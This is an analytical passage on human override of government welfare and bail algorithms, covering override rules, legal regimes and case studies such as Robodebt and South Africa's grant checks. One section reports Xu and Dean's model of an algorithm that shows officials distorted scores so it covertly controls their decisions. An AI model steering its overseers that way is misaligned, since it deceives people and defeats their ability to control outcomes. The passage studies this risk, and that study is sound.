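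## Writing the rules for override

An official can check a claim before it takes effect only if the agency's rules let them act on what they find. The rules have to specify who may override, in which direction, on what grounds and how often, whose approval they need, and what they must record.

### Who may override

Skill at overriding varies widely among colleagues, as it did among the bail judges, so an agency has reason to grant the right to override based on demonstrated skill rather than rank. It can test officials on past cases with known answers, including some that the algorithm got wrong.

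A short test will identify only the weakest officials. If it contains 20 wrong outputs, an official who corrects 40 per cent of errors in the long run will correct between six and ten of them in about three tests out of four. The test also needs far more than 20 right outputs. Overriding one right output in 20 gives a false override rate of 5 per cent, which was enough to make override harmful in the earlier example of an algorithm that is right 90 per cent of the time.

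Officials also need to feel able to use their right to override. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends making clear to officials that they may override, training them on cases where the system was wrong, and ensuring that productivity targets do not make overrides hurt their careers. If accepting an output takes two minutes and overriding it takes 20, an official whose manager counts closed cases could close ten cases by accepting outputs in the time it takes to override one.

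### In which direction

An agency can let officials turn refusals into approvals, approvals into refusals, or both. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, officials reversed 30 wrongful refusals and stopped 10 wrongful grants, but they also refused 15 eligible people and paid 30 ineligible ones. If they behaved the same way under a one-way rule, the results would be:

| Override allowed | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | Total errors | Cost if a refusal counts three times |
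|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Both directions | 35 | 70 | 105 | 175 |
| Only in the applicant's favour | 20 | 80 | 100 | 140 |
| Only against the applicant | 65 | 40 | 105 | 235 |

Allowing overrides only in the applicant's favour results in as many errors as using the algorithm alone, but does less harm if a wrongful refusal is even slightly worse than a wrongful grant.

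Officials in different places may tend to override in different directions, so an agency should check its own records before choosing a rule. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. In the bail trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, most overrides were more lenient than the recommendation. A rule that allowed overrides only towards release would have blocked the overrides that increased detention in those jurisdictions, but permitted most of the overrides in the trial.

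A one-way rule does not stop an official from approving a friend, and it makes little sense when the number of places is fixed, because a favour to one applicant displaces another. Officials also need a way to act when they suspect that an approved claim is false. The agency can let them hold the payment until the claim has been checked, without letting them refuse the claim alone.

### On what grounds

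The best reason to override is a specific fact that the algorithm lacked or had wrong. For *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 policymakers in Los Angeles. One described two clients who might look the same in the database. Both have a disability and a chronic illness, but one has a prosthetic leg and asthma, while the other has schizophrenia and a serious lung disease. The same policymaker said that a shared shelter can retraumatise someone who has spent a long time in jail. A caseworker can state a fact like this in one line, and a colleague can check it.

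Officials need a list of the algorithm's inputs to know whether a score omits a fact. Without that list, they may misjudge what the score leaves out, as some caseworkers in Douglas County did.

Disagreement with the formula is a weaker ground for an override. If an official thinks the formula gives too much weight to old debts, the objection applies to every applicant with old debts, but an override helps only those whose files reach that official. The agency should ask officials to report such objections to whoever maintains the formula, who can change it for everyone.

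No list of grounds will cover every case, so the rule needs an "other" category, perhaps one that requires a second signature. If officials start using "other" for a large share of overrides, the agency should add grounds to the list.

### Reasons and approval

A written reason lets someone else check an override, and can expose outside pressure. A policymaker interviewed by Johnston and colleagues said that when a politician calls about a client, "we have to do it", whatever the client's score. Requiring officials to record who asked for an override gives them some protection against such calls.

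If only overrides need a reason, however, agreeing becomes the easier option for officials. The agency could also ask for reasons in a random tenth of the cases where they accept the output. In the earlier example with 85 overrides per 1,000 claims, that would add about 92 reasons. At five minutes each, writing all 177 would take about 15 hours.

A second person's approval helps only if that person can tell good overrides from bad ones. Those 85 overrides consisted of 40 corrections and 45 false overrides, a net loss of five right decisions. An approver who accepts 90 per cent of the corrections and half of the false overrides turns that loss into a gain of about 13 right decisions. An approver who rejects a random half of both halves the loss. One who signs everything changes nothing. Approvers therefore need to see the documents as well as the official's note. They could also compare the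 two possible decisions without knowing which one came from the algorithm.

An approval rule can favour one outcome over another, as Allegheny County's did by making flagged reports harder to close. Green notes that agencies already use written reasons and supervisor approval, but that researchers still need to evaluate both measures.

### Limiting the number of overrides

An agency might cap overrides so that officials save them for strong cases. Pokharel and colleagues model an official who has *K* overrides to use over *T* decisions. In each decision, two households compete for one place. The default rule gives it to the household that is worse off, even when the other would benefit more. The gain from an override is the difference in benefit, which the official learns only when the case arrives. The official should override if the gain is at least as large as the value of keeping the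 override for later.

Suppose that an official has two cases left and one override. In each case, overriding would gain nothing half of the time, 20 a quarter of the time and 100 a quarter of the time. An override saved for the second case is worth

0.25 × 20 + 0.25 × 100 = 30

The official should therefore pass up a gain of 20 in the first case but take a gain of 100. The average gain is then 47.5, compared with 45 if the official uses the override at the first opportunity and 60 if there is no cap.

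Even with perfect judgement, the cap reduces the gain by 12.5. It is worthwhile only if officials misjudge their weaker cases. If the cases that look like a gain of 20 actually cause a loss of 20, capped and uncapped officials do equally well, and if the loss is larger, the cap helps.

A cap also makes the outcome depend on timing. An applicant whose override would gain 20 will not get it if their case comes first but may get it if their case comes second, because the official no longer has a reason to save the override.

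The main result of Pokharel and colleagues is that how often an official should override depends on how often exceptionally large gains occur. The overall size of the gains has no effect, because doubling every gain also doubles the value of waiting. In simulations with two decisions and one override, the official should use it on the first decision about 35 per cent of the time when extreme gains are very rare, but less than 1 per cent of the time when a few gains are enormous. A cap that suits routine adjustments may therefore be wrong for an office where one override in a hundred prevents a disaster.

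Pokharel and colleagues' data cannot show whether caps work, because the caseworkers in St. Louis had no explicit cap. The records cover placements in emergency shelters or transitional housing from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers relied on their own judgement rather than an algorithm. The researchers fitted a simple decision tree to those placements and counted every departure from it as an override.

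When about four more households than usual (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would send someone to a shelter against the tree's prediction were 19 per cent lower. The odds of any override were 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. This could be because caseworkers use up their discretion early in the week, or because households that have waited all weekend are in greater difficulty.

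### When errors arrive together

In the model, the gain in one case is independent of the gain in the next. This does not hold when a software fault affects many applicants in the same way. If both cases in the example always had the same gain, an official with no cap would still gain 60 on average, but an official with one override would gain only 30. The cap would then reduce the average gain by 30 instead of 12.5. In a larger office, an official with five overrides a month could help only five of 40 applicants whom a faulty data feed had wrongly refused.

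Officials should therefore be able to report a suspected fault without using up an override, and the agency should stop acting on the affected outputs while it investigates.

A cap on overrides doesn't ensure that the remaining ones serve the agency's aims, either. In simulations by Tschiatschek and colleagues, an overseer could pursue different priorities by changing 1 per cent of decisions. They also simulated overseers who each handled one part of the population. When these overseers corrected some decisions to match the recorded right answers, accuracy rose from 45 to 55 per cent, but one of the two measures of unfairness rose by a fifth. A coin toss would have been right about half the time on this task, so the figures illustrate the risk but are a poor guide to its size.

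They suggest showing officials running totals of decisions across the agency, so that each can see how local choices add up. They also recommend reviewing the reasons of officials who often depart from the algorithm. An agency could use this review instead of a cap on overrides, because officials could still override the algorithm when several errors occur at once.

### What officials see, and when

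An agency can ask officials to record their own judgement before it shows them the algorithm's output. Green considers this promising and cites experiments in which it improved decisions, though results elsewhere are mixed. Letting officials change their minds without giving a reason can make them less likely to defend their first view. The agency also doesn't need a first judgement in every case, since a random fifth of cases would show what officials know independently of the algorithm and take much less time.

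Middling scores are harder to handle. An agency might hide them because Douglas County's teams mostly ignored them, but this would remove little except detail, since officials would soon learn that a blank means a middling score. Where the algorithm applies a cut-off, a score's distance from it helps officials judge whether an error could have changed the result. If applicants need 60 points for a grant, one wrong entry could have changed the result for an applicant who scored 59, while several would probably have to be wrong for one who scored 20.

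*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends showing officials how confident the system is, what drove its output and what its limits are. But in studies Green reviews, explanations did not help people use predictions better, and sometimes made them trust wrong predictions more. In one experiment, people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting its errors.

An explanation such as "Refused because income is above the limit" describes what the algorithm did with its data, but an official may need evidence, such as a payroll record, to check whether the data was right. An agency could put each important input beside its source, then test whether officials catch more errors.

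The display can also change what officials consider. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and members of the public to give more weight to risk in simulated cases. Officials who must also consider hardship may need to see information about it on the same screen as the risk score.

### Steering a decision that stays formally free

An official can be free to reject every recommendation and still make the decisions that the algorithm's designer wants. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) models an algorithm that adjusts its recommendations to the person who reads them. In one example, a loan manager underestimates high chances of repayment. When the true chance is 80 per cent and the algorithm displays that figure, the manager acts as if it were 67 per cent. An algorithm that has learned this habit displays 94 per cent instead, so the manager acts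 as if the chance were 80 per cent.

In another example, a judge is more lenient towards women than towards men with the same score. The algorithm shows the judge a score of 0.27 for a woman and 0.64 for a man so that both get a decision of 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1.

This kind of steering can produce any decision that some recommendation would lead the official to make. In the model, if an official has seen different scores for applicants the official could not otherwise tell apart, a designer can learn the official's habits from past decisions, even when every earlier recommendation was honest.

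Officials who notice the distortion can correct for it. Xu and Dean show that if a lenient official and the algorithm then take turns adjusting to each other, the official approves more and more generously and the algorithm recommends ever lower values, until the recommendations carry almost no information. If each instead accounts for the other's response in advance, the algorithm gives only a broad range, or nothing useful when their aims differ enough.

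The model is theoretical and assumes that the algorithm can identify the ideal decision and that the official has no soft information, though such information is often the main reason to keep an official involved. But it shows why an agency should not treat the right to say no as proof of real authority. Xu and Dean use the term "accountability laundering" for a system that secretly controls decisions while officials take responsibility for them.

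A designer can also steer officials without using false numbers, for example by choosing the default or the point at which a case turns red on the screen. One of the Los Angeles policymakers warned that a suggestion can become a rule when case managers have to decide quickly and under stress. To make steering easier to detect, an agency can require the same output for the same application whichever official is logged in, and keep a copy of what each official saw.

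### Green's case against relying on override

Better rules may not be enough. Green surveyed 41 laws, policies and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies make flawed systems look safe. He would require agencies to justify an algorithm and show that oversight works before they adopt it.

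The results for the bail judges and the food-assistance caseworkers give considerable support to the claim that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. Green adds that automation bias persists after training, and that it makes little sense to adopt an algorithm because it outperforms people and then ask those people to check it.

That last point is weaker than it looks, because an official who is less accurate than an algorithm overall can still catch particular errors by checking independent evidence. Green himself notes that staff in Allegheny County overrode many errors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, observes that most work on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. The evidence justifies doubting that oversight works in any given office, but it does not show that oversight can't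 work.

Green gives several examples of how oversight makes flawed systems look safe. Austria's employment service promoted its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. After facial recognition led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green argues that if an algorithm needs frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

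These cases show that agencies use human oversight to defend their systems, though the agencies might have adopted the systems anyway. But the argument does not depend entirely on officials being poor overseers. Even perfect oversight would not justify a system whose purpose is unjust, and it might make the system harder to oppose.

Green's remedy has two stages. An agency first publishes a written case for the algorithm, including experiments that test whether people can oversee it. The public or an elected body then approves or rejects the proposal, as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, does for surveillance technology. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, the right design depends on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs:

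| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |

This puts the burden of proof on the algorithm, which could preserve bad human decisions. Dakar's officials would have kept undervaluing expensive property while the tax authority gathered its evidence. An agency should therefore test unaided officials to the same standard. The proposal also asks for laboratory experiments, even though artificial tasks are a poor guide to real work. Judges in Kentucky changed their decisions in response to a risk tool and then drifted back toward their old habits, according to research that Green cites as a reason to keep monitoring after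 adoption. After the experiments, a small pilot with live cases would be useful before full adoption.

The strongest reply to Green is that some officials do correct errors, so removing override everywhere would waste their knowledge, and that people may be owed a human hearing whether or not it makes decisions more accurate. Green accepts much of this. He cites Reuben Binns's argument that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context, and he does not propose leaving algorithms to operate alone.

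An official's right to override an algorithm does not guarantee the applicant a hearing, because the official may read only the score and the file. An appeal provides a hearing, but only after the harm and only for people who know how to ask for one. An agency can meet its obligation to hear applicants by letting them speak, before a refusal takes effect, to someone who can change it. The agency would still need separate evidence to claim that these hearings make its decisions more accurate.

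### A model rule for a grants office

Suppose an office makes hardship payments of up to £1,000, with no fixed number of grants. An algorithm proposes to approve or refuse each application, and a caseworker sees the proposal before it takes effect. The numbers below are starting points for the office to adjust.

1. *Caseworkers may override once they have passed a test on past cases, but not for people they know or applicants whose data they entered.* Skill varies between colleagues, and someone who controls both the data and the override could get anyone approved.

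2. *A caseworker may change a refusal to an approval. A caseworker who doubts an approval may hold it for five working days while a colleague checks it and decides.* A wrongful refusal can leave a household without food or heating. The hold gives the office a way to stop false claims without letting one person's suspicion settle the matter.

3. *Each override must identify a fact that the algorithm lacked or had wrong, with evidence where it exists, and name anyone who asked for the override. Any other ground needs a colleague's signature.* Colleagues can check a fact, while complaints about the formula should lead to a change for everyone.

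4. *Caseworkers also give a reason for a random tenth of the proposals they accept.* Otherwise, agreeing would always be less work.

5. *A randomly chosen colleague must approve overrides worth more than £500 within two working days. If the colleague does not reply, a manager decides the next day.* This limits what one caseworker can give away and stops a slow reply from becoming a refusal.

6. *There is no cap on overrides. If a caseworker overrides more than a tenth of proposals in a month, a colleague reviews a sample of that caseworker's overrides and acceptances.* A high rate may mean poor judgement or a faulty algorithm, and only the cases can show which.

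7. *If three overrides in a week cite the same fault, the office stops acting on refusals that the fault could affect until someone has investigated.* Correcting a shared error one case at a time would miss applicants whose caseworkers had not noticed it.

8. *Caseworkers see the application and its evidence first, and record a provisional view in a random fifth of cases. They then see the proposal, the score's distance from the cut-off and the data used.* They can then compare the proposal with the evidence, and the office learns what they would have decided alone.

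9. *The same application produces the same display for every caseworker, and the office keeps a copy.* An auditor can then check whether anyone has adjusted the output to influence a particular caseworker.

10. *Before a refusal takes effect, the applicant may speak to a caseworker who has the power to change it.* Some applicants will supply a fact that changes the decision, and the others will at least have had a hearing.

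## When a recommendation counts as a decision in law

An agency that followed these rules could reasonably call its algorithm advisory. A court might still disagree, because some courts consider how a score affects people, whatever the agency calls it. Formal and real authority can therefore differ in law as well. If a score counts as the decision, the person it concerns may gain rights to an explanation, a hearing or a human review.

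### The EU rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The processing need not involve machine learning, so the rule can cover a simple formula.

The article has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. Public bodies will usually need to rely on legal authorisation.

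An agency can't avoid Article 22 by having someone sign each result. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender turned down a woman, known as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her. It gave her her score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said its clients made the actual decisions.

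The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the score played "a determining role" in granting credit. It relied on a German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the conclusion depends heavily on that finding, since a score is not obviously a decision.

The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made one. The bank could not explain the score either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

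The Court described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so an agency cannot wait for a complaint before checking whether it complies. The Court's finding about banks concerned only low scores, so an agency should look separately at the outputs that hurt people. Suppose a system proposes refusing 100 of 1,000 claims, and officials override 60 of its outputs, only three of which are proposed refusals. The overall override rate is 6 per cent, but 97 per cent of the proposed refusals stand.

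The Court did not say what percentage would be too high. Its reasoning also dealt with three separate parties, whereas a benefits agency often produces and uses its own scores. The gap in legal protection is then smaller, because the same agency can explain both the score and the decision. A court might instead focus on whether the agency's officials really took part in the decision.

### What the AI Act requires of overseers

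The EU's AI Act also covers systems that leave the decision to a person. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and the list in its Annex III includes AI that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for benefits. Calling such a system advisory does not take it off the list. A system that only prepares material for an assessment may be exempt, but not if it profiles people.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers, the organisations that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them. In the text that activeMind.legal reproduces, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations to people who make decisions. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on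 human oversight needs* adds that they must be able to stop the system or override its output.

The Act specifies how many people must check a result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the second cannot merely countersign. There are some exceptions for policing and migration.

The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that, by concentrating on providers, the Act does too little about design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the awareness duty is hard to enforce. A provider can put a warning on the screen but doesn't set the caseload, which is up to the agency. Agencies also have some duties under the Act, including choosing overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

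None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. It also delayed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies.

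The Act also generally excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Much of the harm described below came from averaging incomes or matching records, which would probably not count as AI under the Act.

### The UK's 2025 changes

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with new provisions. Under these, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The EU version prohibits such automation except in listed cases.

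Stricter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, including those about disability benefits. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement. The SCHUFA ruling came after Brexit, so it does not bind UK courts, though they may take it into account.

### South Africa's automated grant checks

South Africa's constitution gives people who cannot support themselves a right to social assistance, and South African campaigners relied on it to challenge the automated system used for the Social Relief of Distress grant. The grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to adults who have almost no income. From April 2022 people could apply only online. Software then checked their bank accounts and several government databases, and if the results conflicted, the bank check prevailed.

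The High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) describes weaknesses in both checks. The bank check failed anyone whose account received more than R624 in a month, even if the money was a one-off gift or belonged to a relative who shared the account. The databases were often out of date, so someone could lose the grant because an old record still listed them as receiving student aid or unemployment insurance.

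Rejected applicants could appeal but could not submit new evidence, so an applicant who had held R1,000 for a neighbour had no way to prove it. During the case, the government conceded that the appeal process was too narrow.

Judge Leonard Twala held that both checks were unfair and unreasonable. He also found that the government used them to keep spending down. The government accepted that about 18.3 million people had too little to live on, but the budget allowed for 10.5 million. In Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026), a researcher for one of the applicants says that officials added the barriers after the Treasury had set the budget.

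Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. Automation did not cause the whole drop, because the new regulations also lowered the income limit.

The Treasury argued that a grant on this scale attracts fraud and that no other method proves income as reliably. Twala accepted that the risk of abuse was large, but not that it justified excluding eligible people. He also objected to giving officials "unfettered discretion" when the two checks conflicted. That objection is hard to reconcile with a rule that the bank check always prevails, which leaves officials little to decide. But it suggests that an agency should give officials criteria for resolving a conflict as well as the power to do so.

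The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026 and has reserved judgment, according to Bizcommunity's *Sassa’s R370-a-month grant has its day in the Supreme Court of Appeal*. allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful* reports the Treasury's argument that Twala mistook the grant for a general anti-poverty programme and wrongly assumed that the state should have budgeted for about 18 million people.

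The campaigners told the appeal court that the databases wrongly exclude 33 per cent of applicants and that 99 per cent of appeals fail (Roberts 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The first figure is close to the 35 per cent false rejection rate that researchers at the University of Cape Town estimated in 2021 from the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs. Neither figure comes from re-examining individual cases, as ground truth would require. The failure rate for appeals is weak evidence of whether the original decisions were right, since an appeal that uses the same data will usually reach the same answer.

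The legal scholar Mark Gaffley concludes in *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026) that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful but need monitoring. This is consistent with the judgment, in which the court faulted these checks for what they measured and for the lack of any way to correct them.

### American due process and mandatory software

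The US Constitution requires due process before the government takes someone's property, and welfare payments can count as property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must receive notice and a hearing before the government ends their payments. Under a 1988 federal law, agencies may not stop anyone's payments because of a computer match until they have verified the match and let the person respond.

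*The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article in The Contrarian by the entrepreneur Reuben Steiger, argues that agencies provide these protections in form only. Their notices give as the reason a code that the recipient cannot contest, and they allow an appeal only after the payments have stopped.

A hearing is also less useful if software has already limited what the official could decide. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, gives the example of the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT), which examiners at the Social Security Administration must use when they first assess a disability claim. The tool takes them through five steps that the regulations prescribe and uses their answers to generate the official explanation, which a judge reads if the claimant appeals.

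eCAT makes no recommendation, so the examiner formally has full authority over the decision. But in one update, the agency configured the tool so that examiners could no longer inadvertently base a decision on a particular medical-vocational rule, without changing the regulation. Talbert worries that when software blocks a line of reasoning, that reasoning also disappears from the explanation. A judge would see no sign that the examiner might have considered it.

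His stronger example comes from Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which removed "release" from the recommendations its risk tool could make about detained immigrants. One study estimated that this halved the number of releases.

American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it can bind people. Talbert would extend this requirement to software changes that significantly affect outcomes or the reasoning available to officials, if three conditions hold. These are that officials are required to use the system for decisions about benefits, liberty or similar interests, that the system restricts reasoning the law permits, and that the restriction carries over into the record that courts review.

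An agency could answer that such a tool only organises work, and the law exempts purely procedural rules from public comment. Blocking an option can also prevent mistakes, which seems to have been the purpose of the eCAT update. Talbert does not show that any claimant lost a benefit because of the update. He argues about how the law should treat such changes. An agency could address much of his argument without formal rulemaking by publishing the changes and giving examiners a free-text field for reasoning that the menus leave out.

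### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to find welfare overpayments, ran from 2015 to 2019. It averaged a person's annual income from tax records over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work. The government could then demand their benefits back.

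Officials used to investigate such discrepancies themselves, for example by contacting employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the calculation, often with payslips several years old. In *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles*, Hatipoğlu describes this as transferring work, proof and risk to people who might struggle with online systems. He argues that human review can come too late if an algorithm has already shifted the burden of proof.

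Recipients could also appeal to a tribunal, and some won because averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not challenge those rulings in court and kept using the method for everyone else. Its lawyers had warned before the launch that averaging might be unlawful.

In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A Royal Commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

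### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The model behind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal scored applications by their risk of error or fraud, and foreign nationality raised the score. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand before any decision was made. But Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials were not told why an application had scored highly, so they did not know what to look for or which suspicions to discount.

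After a review, parents who had made a small mistake, such as failing to pay part of their own contribution, often had to repay the whole benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this approach until 2019, so appeals offered little protection.

The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The model did not select all of them, because the tax authority also investigated whole childcare agencies and everyone who used them. A better model would have spared some families from review but would not have changed the repayment rule.

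### Unemployment fraud in Michigan

In 2013, Michigan introduced MiDAS, a system to detect fraud in unemployment claims. It looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported and, like Robodebt, sometimes spread earnings evenly over a period when the person had worked only part of the time. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire. Anyone who did not reply within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the amount in question.

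The questionnaire was supposed to give people a chance to respond. But MiDAS often sent it to online accounts that claimants had stopped using when their benefits ended, sometimes years before.

The Contrarian repeats the best-known figure, that 93 per cent of the system's fraud findings were wrong, and adds that the state paid $20 million. The 93 per cent comes from the agency's review of about 22,000 fully automated findings. Robert Charette reported the results of a larger review in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018:

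| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, there were about 44,000 wrong findings of fraud. Cases involving staff went wrong about half as often, but staff may have handled different kinds of case, so the table does not show how many errors they prevented. Adding a person was still far from enough, since nearly 10,000 people received a wrong finding of fraud in cases that staff had handled.

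### Child Benefit in the UK

HMRC's matching of Child Benefit records against travel data, described earlier, relied on incomplete information about journeys. Polish Express, relaying cases from The Guardian, describes a parent who lost payments over a flight the family never took because a child had a seizure at check-in. Another had gone abroad to collect her husband's remains, and the records did not show her return.

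HMRC had dropped the payroll check, so the first effective check came when parents proved they still lived in the country. HMRC stopped payments to 23,794 parents, of whom 17,048 turned out to be eligible and just over 1,100 ineligible. More than 5,500 cases were still open. About 94 per cent of the suspensions in resolved cases were therefore wrong.

The National Audit Office's figure of over 8,000 eligible claimants is much lower. It may cover a narrower group, but even that number would mean at least a third of the suspensions were mistaken.

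### How to tell whether an official's role is real

Someone judging a system like these can learn more from how officials work than from the job description. An official needs time, evidence and authority all at once, because plenty of time is no use to someone who cannot change the result. Four questions help to establish whether they have them:

- *How long does the official have for each case?* Someone who handles 120 cases in a seven-hour day has three and a half minutes for each. If telephoning an employer takes ten minutes, they could do it in at most 42 of those cases, even if they did nothing else all day. The agency should compare the time that a proper check takes with the time that officials actually spend, as the system's own logs record it.

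- *What can the official see that the algorithm did not use or produce?* The Dutch reviewers did not know the reasons for a high score, and South Africa's appeals excluded new evidence. An evaluator can take a few wrong outputs and ask whether anything on the official's screen, or within easy reach, would have exposed the error.

- *Can the official change the result before it takes effect?* The software has to accept a different answer, which an evaluator can test by trying to enter one. It also matters whether the official needs a manager's permission or risks missing a target. In Robodebt and the Child Benefit suspensions, the person affected had to start the correction, often after losing money.

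- *How often have officials changed outcomes, and in whose favour?* The agency should be able to produce examples, with reasons, and show separately how many unfavourable outputs officials reversed. If it has thousands of proposed refusals and no reversals, it needs evidence that the refusals were right before it can claim that anyone was deciding. The record should also show what happened next, since Australia's tribunal corrected individual debts while the government kept calculating new ones in the same way.

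## Testing and monitoring a design

An agency that almost never reverses a refusal can show that its refusals are right only by checking them against ground truth. It should start before launch, with tests that cannot harm applicants, and move to live cases only if those go well:

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Score past cases | How often the algorithm is right where the answer is known | How it performs on new cases, or how officials respond to it |
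| Run it silently beside officials | How it performs on current cases, and where officials disagree with it | Whether officials would use it well, or how applicants would adapt |
| Randomise live cases | Whether advice improves decisions, and whether override does | Rare harms and slow changes in habits |
| Monitor after launch | New faults and manipulation | What would have happened without the system, unless some cases still go without it |

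The third stage compares officials alone, officials with advice and, where the law allows, the algorithm alone, as described earlier. If cases are randomised individually, officials who see advice on some cases may apply what they learn to the rest, which would hide part of the advice's effect. Randomising whole teams reduces this problem but requires more officials.

### What Amsterdam's tests missed

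Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the city trained the model on past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation worthy". Staff normally flagged only about 7 per cent of beneficiaries, so good results on the past cases would have been weak evidence of how the model would perform on ordinary applicants.

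The city next ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. The city changed the weights in the training data, which removed most of the bias against applicants with a migration background.

In a live pilot from June to August 2023, the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations increased, but they were barely more likely than before to find a problem. Lighthouse Reports suggests the cut-off was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the reversed bias.

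According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city planned to decide after the pilot whether the new way of working was better. But the model had completely replaced the old process, so the city had no current staff decisions to compare it with. Leaving a random tenth of applications with staff would have provided that comparison.

### When nobody learns the right answer

Some tests fail because no one learns the right answer. For example, a bank doesn't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) calls this the problem of selective labels. It cites research showing that tests on approved borrowers alone misrepresent how accurate a credit model is for all applicants.

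*Expert re-decision* works when the answer is a fact that someone can still establish, such as whether an applicant's income was below the limit. The experts should not see the algorithm's output or the official's decision. They also need to be very accurate. If an algorithm is right 90 per cent of the time and experts independently err in 5 per cent of cases, about a third of the outputs they call wrong will be right. A second expert should therefore check apparent errors, along with a sample of the other cases.

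Experts cannot establish what a detained defendant would have done if released. But when cases are randomly assigned to officials, the outcomes under lenient officials suggest what would have happened to people whom strict officials refused. Angelova and colleagues used this method, which requires many cases, to study bail judges.

*Random approval near the cut-off* lets an agency observe outcomes for applicants it would otherwise refuse. If a loan scheme requires 60 points, the agency could approve a random half of the applicants who score between 55 and 59 and see how many repay. The result would not show how applicants who score 20 would do. A lottery is easiest to justify when equally qualified applicants outnumber the places available. An agency cannot use one to refuse people a benefit they are legally entitled to.

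### The bail trial in Dane County

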